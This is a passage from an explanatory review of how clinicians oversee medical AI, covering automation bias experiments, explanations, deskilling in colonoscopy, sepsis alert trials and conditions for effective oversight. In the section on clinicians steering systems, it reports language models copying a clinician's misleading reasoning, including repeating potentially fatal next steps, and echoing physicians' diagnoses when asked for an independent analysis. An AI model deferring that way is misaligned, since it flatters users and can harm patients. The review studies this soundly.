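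Without heatmaps, a biased prediction did about four times as much harm as an ordinary one did good. At that rate, clinicians would be better off without predictions once more than about a fifth of the predictions were biased. This estimate assumes that clinicians react the same way when biased predictions are rarer than they were in the experiment. Each clinician also saw only three cases with biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn that something was wrong with the model.

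Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, which covered how to check the models' output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

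Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although its use was optional.

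Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that this may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A wrong laboratory result will also make a doctor's diagnosis less accurate, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14 points measure the gap between good and bad advice. They don't show that physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none, or that physicians trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague.

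*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians read X-rays alongside accurate or inaccurate advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human. All the physicians were susceptible to inaccurate advice, whatever its label. This supports the view that doctors rely on any plausible advice, not only advice from machines. If so, warning them about machines will do less than giving them a way to check the advice. Inaccurate advice can harm patients whatever its source, and a flawed model can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

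### Good advice that goes unused

Doctors can also benefit too little from a system that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model in addition to their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model effectively, so the result does not prove that they distrusted it.

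In the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did not follow the CORA system's correct answer in 61 decisions, and they abandoned their own correct answer in 17 decisions when CORA was wrong. CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so physicians had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

These physicians had to judge whether each document CORA cited supported its answer, with the names of the guidelines and textbooks hidden. Checking sources therefore did not eliminate either error. It may still have reduced them, but every physician checked sources, so there was no comparison group. They also read the documents after seeing CORA's answer, which may have influenced what they found.

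### What explanations do

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can tell good predictions from bad ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration has called for models whose logic clinicians can review. But an explanation can also simply make people follow a system more closely. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with lay people and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

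The 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. For each person, the model was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One gave only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The others added a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall, with these changes in percentage points for each display:

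| Display | When the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They did better overall because the model was right five times out of six. Lay people found them persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them poor. When the model was wrong, they also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

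The 153 physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. The model was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first guess was right in 11.5% of cases, and the model's predictions raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most and the written explanation least, though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy.

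Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the model's mistakes. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. But physicians who are right about one case in nine have very little accuracy to lose, so the result is weak evidence that they would resist wrong advice on cases they can normally solve. Medical students relied on the model more than the physicians did on the same task, which is some independent support for the idea that experience protects people.

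Written explanations helped physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 when they had the explanations and 0.08 when they worked without AI. In practice, a physician who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, but physicians in the experiment could do neither. They also had no medical history and could not examine the patient.

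In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

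Step-by-step reasoning names findings that a radiologist can look for on the scan, which may make errors easier to catch than a heatmap would. But the advice was also slightly more accurate. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a diagnosis alone was no longer statistically significant.

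Evidence on heatmaps is weaker still. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The additional gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant.

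Showing physicians several options instead of one recommendation did not improve their decisions in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when they saw a single recommendation, 47.9% when they saw two or three options to consider, and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid. Neither set of options did significantly better or worse than no advice. The single recommendation did significantly better than the options to avoid, which sometimes steered physicians away from good treatments. Some physicians commented that conflicting options were frustrating, while a few wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with made them think harder.

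### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice, with repeated use, when a system's predictions do not come true. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

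The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
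|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices help explain why they did not learn that the drug was useless. In the second experiment, the average physician gave it to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and to about 11 "less sensitive" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rate was the same, but a physician who remembered recoveries rather than rates would recall twice as many in the "highly sensitive" group. To see that the drug had no effect, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but because they followed the label, they left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average.

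In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how they used the drug. That experiment's rating for the "less sensitive" group was almost exactly right, so the label seems to have inflated expectations in one group more than it lowered them in the other.

In this artificial task, physicians knew only each patient's label and were not told whether anyone had validated the system, so trusting it at first was reasonable. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that AI was the cause. Vinas and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the general public. Learning would be harder on a real ward in one respect, because outcomes arrive days later and many other things affect them.

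### Who goes first

Forming a view before seeing a prediction might keep a doctor from anchoring on it, but Xu and colleagues found that people's final answers were about as accurate when they saw the prediction first. This was true of both lay people and physicians. The study randomly assigned about half the participants to judge a photograph before seeing the prediction and then answer again. The others saw the prediction with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden.

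The order may have affected how people reached their answers. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were right only when the model was right. Seeing the model's prediction first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations, but there were only about 19 physicians for each combination of order and display. The measure is also crude, because someone who thinks independently but cannot solve the few cases the model gets wrong counts as deferential.

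*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders when the AI also acted as a critic. Seventy American physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the system each analysed a written case, and the system then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could question the system before giving a final answer.

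| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with usual resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI and its critique | 82% |
| AI first, then physician and critique | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did significantly better with the AI than with usual resources, whether they saw its analysis before or after making their own. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. This counts against a general rule that the clinician should go first, at least when the system is more accurate than the clinician. The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, which is when going first should protect the clinician most.

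In the physician-first group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new design. Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring and found no significant benefit from an ordinary chat interface. The explanation is plausible, but the two trials tested different physicians at different times. Every physician with AI in the Everett trial also received the critique, so that trial cannot show how much the critique contributed.

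### When the clinician steers the system

Letting the clinician go first creates another problem if the system can read the clinician's answer, because the system may then repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first and in 3% when the AI had.

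Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning affects the answers of 21 versions of language models from five developers. They asked each model for possible diagnoses and next steps in 61 difficult published cases, then asked again with a clinician's reasoning attached, while still telling the model to do its own analysis. In some runs the reasoning came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, and in others it imitated an inexperienced clinician who had missed it.

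With the expert's reasoning, the models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, and all 21 versions improved. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. With the misleading reasoning, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was significant in 14 versions and ranged from zero in one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points in GPT-4o.

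The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, which independent clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to death, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Developers have since released newer models, and the wide range suggests that a hospital should test the model it plans to use. The cases were simulated, so they show how models respond to a clinician's view but not how often patients would be harmed.

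A second opinion is valuable because it can be wrong about different patients than the first. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of the 20 patients the doctor is wrong about, the system gives a different answer for 16, which gives the doctor a reason to look again. Their answers match for 68 patients and are correct for 64 of those, or 94%.

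If the system instead copies the doctor's answer for half the patients, whether or not that answer is right, it disagrees with only 8 of the doctor's 20 mistakes. The two agree more often, on 84 patients, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right, because their shared answer is correct for only 72 of those patients, or 86%.

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test, and the order itself can raise the patient's predicted risk in a sepsis model. The higher figure then seems to confirm the doctor's suspicion, although it partly reflects that suspicion.

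### Loss of skill

Relying on a system may also make clinicians worse at working without it, which would leave them less able to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether doctors used it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

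This was a comparison over time, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once AI had arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation and other changes in the patients could also explain the result. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI rather than become less able to search.

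A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
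|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial had no group that never used AI. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve over such a period, so a lack of change could hide some loss of skill. The trial also used a different AI system from the Polish study and counted polyps rather than confirmed adenomas.

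Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones, but they studied only six doctors and used past records. Together, the colonoscopy studies give reason to worry about loss of skill but do not establish it. They also concern spotting things on a screen, and did not measure the different skill a nurse would lose by no longer checking patients because no sepsis alert has arrived.

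### Safeguards

Direct experimental evidence supports attaching a warning to each piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three other language models rated each recommendation, and the physicians saw the average.

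Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it cannot show which one worked. The traffic light also gave physicians the verdict of three more systems, so it was more than a reminder to be careful. Other models may detect an error that researchers have inserted more easily than one that language models commonly make, and the light will be green if they all make the same mistake.

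Hospitals can also reduce the clinician's influence on the system. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times per case and kept only next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the three models they tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. These results concern the models' output, and nobody has yet shown that doctors make better decisions when they use it.

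Step-by-step explanations and structured critiques have each improved diagnosis in one experiment, which tested a single system on written cases. The evidence for AI training is weaker, because the physicians in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had all received it, leaving no untrained group for comparison. Many recommend that clinicians record their own view before seeing the prediction, but the two experiments that compared this with the reverse order found no overall gain in accuracy. Other proposals remain largely untested, including displays that adapt to how much a user defers to the AI and an automatic second human opinion when AI changes a doctor's mind.

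It is also hard for doctors to record their own view before seeing an alert, since the alert is often the reason they have come to the bedside. The hospital could withhold the 15% figure until the doctor has examined the woman and entered an estimate. However, the doctor would still know that her risk had passed the threshold, and the extra step would take time on a busy ward.

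## Acting on alerts on the ward

Nurses on an ordinary ward look after several patients at once, so a patient can get worse between checks. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* cites a study of 49 unplanned transfers to intensive care, which linked 46% of them to insufficient monitoring by nurses. Hospitals use alerts to find patients who are getting worse sooner. Whether an alert helps depends on who reads it, what that person can do about it, and what else needs doing at the time.

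### One alert during a shift

Suppose the alert for the woman on the surgical ward reaches her nurse at 14:00, while the nurse is giving another patient his medicines. The nurse finishes, counts the woman's pulse by hand, rechecks her blood pressure and temperature, looks at the wound and calls the doctor at 14:20. The doctor is admitting another patient and reaches the bedside at 15:00. If the doctor decides on antibiotics, the woman might get the first dose at 15:40. Even though nobody on the ward was slow, this response would use up most of the two-hour median warning that early alerts gave in the Boston study.

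Hospitals differ in who receives alerts. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes an American trial of 19,116 patients, published by Bailey and colleagues in 2013, in which real-time alerts went to the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific, meaning that they rarely fired for patients who did not deteriorate, but they did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in one emergency department that combined a sepsis flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the system and 3.0 hours without it. Part of the explanation may be that a pharmacist can prepare the drug, whereas a nurse manager has to find someone else to act. But the two trials studied different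 illnesses in different settings.

The right to dismiss an alert also works differently for nurses and doctors. On most wards, a nurse can check the patient and call for help but cannot prescribe antibiotics. A doctor therefore reviews the nurse's judgement when the nurse agrees with an alert, but may never learn of an alert the nurse dismisses. A hospital can reduce the risk of a wrong dismissal by alerting the doctor directly if the patient's score keeps rising.

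Nurses also need authority to act without an alert. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before a patient's vital signs change. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score should therefore be able to call a doctor without first having to justify disagreeing with the score.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what a hospital should settle in advance: who reviews the output and when, what information they have, how much room they have for independent judgement, what power they have to override or reverse a decision, and how they document the review. A useful record of the woman's alert would include when it arrived, when somebody opened it, the decision and the reason. If the entry reads only "dismissed", a reader can't tell whether the nurse found a loose sensor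 or was too busy to look.

### The work each true case requires

The number of alerts that staff review for each true case is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. At 20%, they review five alerts to find one patient with the condition. The table assumes that a nurse and a doctor together spend 15 minutes on each alert:

| Positive predictive value | Alerts per true case | Staff time per true case |
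|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 14.5% (Boston study, by stay) | 7 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 4% (Boston study, by hour) | 25 | 6 hours 15 minutes |

The hourly figure counts a patient once for every hour their score stays high. A hospital that mutes repeat alerts would have a workload between the figures in the last two rows.

Some true alerts also give staff no new information. Of 100 alerts at a positive predictive value of 20%, 20 concern patients with sepsis. If doctors are already treating 12 of them, staff review 12.5 alerts for each patient they would otherwise have missed. If earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those patients, the hospital needs 250 alerts, or about 62 hours of staff time, to prevent one death. That would be a good use of staff time, provided it does not come from the care of other patients who are just as ill.

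Better models reduce the number of alerts staff must work up for each true case. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues, which found 4.9 alerts per true case with statistical models and 7.1 with older scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs. A hospital can also limit the model to patients who already look unwell. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Danish study of about 2.1 million hospital encounters that compared a machine-learning model with NEWS, a standard points score. The model correctly predicted death within 24 hours for at most 1.9 more patients per 10,000 than NEWS overall, but for 78.1 more per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 7 or higher.

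Patients with a high NEWS already have abnormal vital signs, so staff may be watching them anyway. The Danish researchers used past records and did not show the model's output to anyone, so the extra patients it identified cannot be counted as lives saved.

Too many alerts can make staff respond less often to the true ones. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. A more sensitive alert can therefore help fewer patients. For example, if an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 80% of those alerts, 48% of patients with sepsis get an early response. If the hospital lowers the threshold to catch 75% of cases, but the extra alerts reduce the share that staff act on to 60%, only 45% get an early response.

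#### Reading an override rate

*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, only four of which reported override rates for alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38%, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which alerts staff overrode. For example, two wards might each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 20 of them true, and override 24. Staff on the first ward might override only false alerts, while those on the second override 14 false alerts and ten true ones. Both wards would have an override rate of 24%, but the second would have dismissed half of its true alerts.

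A low override rate can also be a warning sign. If staff override 12% of alerts from a system whose positive predictive value is 20%, then out of every 100 alerts they accept at least 68 that are false. This matters most if accepting an alert means giving the patient antibiotics.

### TREWS and COMPOSER

The best-known evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. The system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. A clinician who could prescribe treatment was asked to confirm or dismiss each alert. In a related study, Henry and colleagues (2022) reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

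Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert. It therefore concerns the speed of the response, and even there it cannot establish the cause. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the patient has obvious sepsis that is easy to treat. In this invented example, 600 patients have obvious sepsis and 400 have an unclear illness. The death rates are 10% and 25% however quickly anyone responds:

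| | Alert answered quickly | Alert answered late |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 12 deaths |
| Unclear illness | 120 patients, 30 deaths | 280 patients, 70 deaths |
| All | 600 patients, 78 deaths (13%) | 400 patients, 82 deaths (20.5%) |

Quick answers to alerts seem to lower the death rate by 7.5 percentage points, although they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was if the record shows it, but not for signs that only the doctor saw. Staffing causes a similar problem, because a ward with enough doctors will answer alerts sooner and probably do everything else better. If a patient dies before anyone can open the alert, that also counts as a late answer. Quick answers could instead look worse than they are if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die.

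COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, sends its alert to the nurse. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments before and after the departments began using it. Afterwards, the share of patients who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower, and the share who received the full set of recommended tests and treatments was 5 percentage points higher. This comparison avoids sorting patients by how quickly staff responded, but it cannot separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital.

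### Randomised trials

If software randomly chooses which patients' alerts to show and which to hide, the two groups should be alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. However, the same nurse may look after patients from both groups and start checking all of them more carefully, which would make the alert look less useful than it is. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem, but patients on one ward resemble each other and share the same staff, so each additional patient adds less information.

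Statisticians measure the information lost by randomising wards instead of patients with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is how similar outcomes are within a ward. With 60,893 hospital stays on 74 wards, m is about 823. If ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 9.2, and the trial would provide about as much information as one that randomised 6,600 patients individually.

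CONCERN, an early warning system built on nurses' notes, has been tested in a trial. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it calculates an hourly score from signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, such as how often and when they make assessments. The care team sees the result as a green, yellow or red category, Liu writes in a review for the newsletter JournalFeed.

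A model can seem to give an earlier warning than it does if its data include signs that staff already suspect a problem. CONCERN uses those signs deliberately. Nurses write their worries in parts of the record that colleagues rarely open, so a doctor may learn something from the score even if the nurse does not.

The trial compared units that had the CONCERN system with units that gave usual care. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that patients in the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The 35.6% figure is a fall in the rate at which patients still in hospital die at any given moment, and does not mean that 35.6% fewer patients died. It also excludes deaths after discharge, and patients with CONCERN went home sooner, so a count of all deaths within a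 fixed period would be a stronger test.

The researchers hoped to reduce unexpected transfers to intensive care, according to *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) instead found that the instantaneous risk of such a transfer was 24.9% higher with the system. The additional transfers may be how CONCERN saved lives, if doctors moved patients to intensive care while they could still recover, but the trial did not test that explanation directly.

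A simpler alert, which followed a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, also did well in a large trial. SCREEN (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025; summarised by Critical Care Reviews) introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia until all of them had it. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening, after adjustment for factors including changes over time.

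Alerts about longer-term risk may help too. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which physicians received a warning if a model predicted from a heart tracing that a patient was at high risk of death. In the alert group, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other patients.

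In a smaller trial of 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, so any effect on survival would probably be small.

#### The trials taken together

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, looked for randomised trials published up to July 2026 and included 28. They compared three kinds of system with usual care. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours the system, and the range in brackets is where the true value lies with 95% probability, given their statistical model:

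| System | Death | Transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Alerts from prediction models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

For prediction models, the result is compatible with either a large reduction in deaths or more than twice the odds of dying. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in every comparison as very low. They advise hospitals not to choose a system by how sophisticated its algorithm is, since its effect may also depend on the patients, how the alert appears and how staff respond.

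The pooled figures for deaths cover only 13,716 observations, so they cannot include the full results of either CONCERN or SCREEN, each of which had more than four times as many patients or stays. Yin and colleagues excluded results expressed as instantaneous risks from the main analysis, and they counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days, whereas SCREEN followed patients for up to 90 days. The pooled estimate is therefore weak evidence against the two large trials. Those trials are good evidence that some alerts reduce deaths in some hospitals. But CONCERN's alerts relied on nurses' behaviour and SCREEN's on a fixed rule, so neither trial shows that a typical sepsis prediction model reduces deaths.

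Such trials are also uncommon. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated three of them on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

### The clinician's share of the effect

These trials compare wards where clinicians receive predictions with wards where they do not. If fewer patients die on the wards with predictions, the predictions may have given clinicians information they lacked, or clinicians may have made the predictions safe to use by ignoring false alarms. The trials measure only the combined effect of predictions and clinicians' judgment, and cannot show whether patients would have done better or worse if nobody had been able to dismiss the alerts.

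Separating them would take a third group. At the woman's hospital, one set of wards could work without alerts, another could let staff decide how to respond to each alert, and a third could order blood cultures automatically at the same threshold. Comparing the last two groups would show what clinicians' decisions add when ordering blood cultures. Yin and colleagues accepted only usual care, hidden alerts, intermittent checks or an existing warning score as the comparison, so they could not compare these two groups in their review.

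Some deployment data show how many errors clinicians stop. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on language-model advice in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Clinicians were free to reject the advice, but 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, so they kept out only 48, or 42%. In 118 encounters, the advice fully removed a risk that had existed before. A recommendation in the notes may not have reached the patient, and a language model's advice is easier to copy into the notes than a sepsis score.

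### Nurses' accounts

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes what such systems are like to work with. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry's power, published the report in November. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose 12-hour night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She uses at least eight AI technologies. While she is checking one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" whose name she never learns sends her to another who is at risk of falling. She also corrects AI-written summaries, and she has spent the week looking for someone with the power to override the scheduling system.

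Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error. They compiled a list of tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, refined it after a workshop, and then studied three products used for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. This method is good at finding problems that a trial would not count, such as interrupted visits, but it cannot show how common they are. Their account of a nurse named Susan also combines many nurses' troubles into one night shift. Wells and Park state their own position openly, describing the spread of these tools as an experimental push by AI firms.

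Other clinicians have found alerts useful. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians who used TREWS and found that they saw the system as a partner, not a substitute for their own judgement. They had come to trust it through experience and the endorsement of colleagues. The study covered only one system and its developers were part of the research team, so these clinicians' views may be no more typical than Susan's.

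In six studies, clinicians used predictive systems in 45% to 89% of eligible cases, but these figures do not show whether they liked the systems, because people may use a tool they dislike if the hospital requires it. The two sets of accounts are also compatible, since the TREWS users could dismiss an alert they disagreed with, while Susan could not find anyone to change her schedule.

### Conditions for effective oversight

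Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue that a clinician's involvement is not enough to protect patients. They set four conditions: knowledge of the system (epistemic capacity), time to assess its output (cognitive space), authority to challenge it (decisional authority), and the practical ability to intervene (intervention effectiveness). They want hospitals to provide for these from the time they buy a system until they withdraw it, so that safety does not depend on one person's vigilance. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the conditions, and Yu (2026) gives the terms in brackets in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*.

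The evidence is mixed on how much it helps clinicians to understand machine learning. Clinicians who worked with TREWS trusted it without understanding machine learning deeply, and doctors trained in AI still followed wrong advice in experiments. A nurse probably gains more from knowing that four in five alerts are false, and that the score is unreliable before the first blood count, than from knowing how the software combines its decision trees.

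If a shift has ten alerts and each review takes 15 minutes of staff time, reviewing them all takes two and a half hours. If the ward can spare only one hour, staff have six minutes for each alert, which may be enough to repeat the vital signs but not to examine and talk to the patient. The hospital can then raise the alert threshold, add staff or accept a shallower review. If the hospital only requires staff to review every alert, whoever is on duty has to make that choice.

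Clinicians can have formal authority to override an alert and still find it hard to use, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, especially if accepting the alert takes one click. A junior nurse may also hesitate to dismiss an alert that the hospital has told everyone to take seriously. Authority is of little use without the means to act on it. If the alert arrives after the patient has become critically ill, or goes to someone who cannot change her treatment, the fourth condition fails even if the other three hold.

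The conditions seem necessary, since it is hard to see how a reviewer could stop an error if any one were missing. The trials on wards did not vary these conditions, so they do not show how much of each a clinician needs. A hospital could test this by randomly giving some wards a nurse whose only task is to review alerts, then comparing missed cases and unnecessary treatment with those on other wards.

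#### Symbolic review

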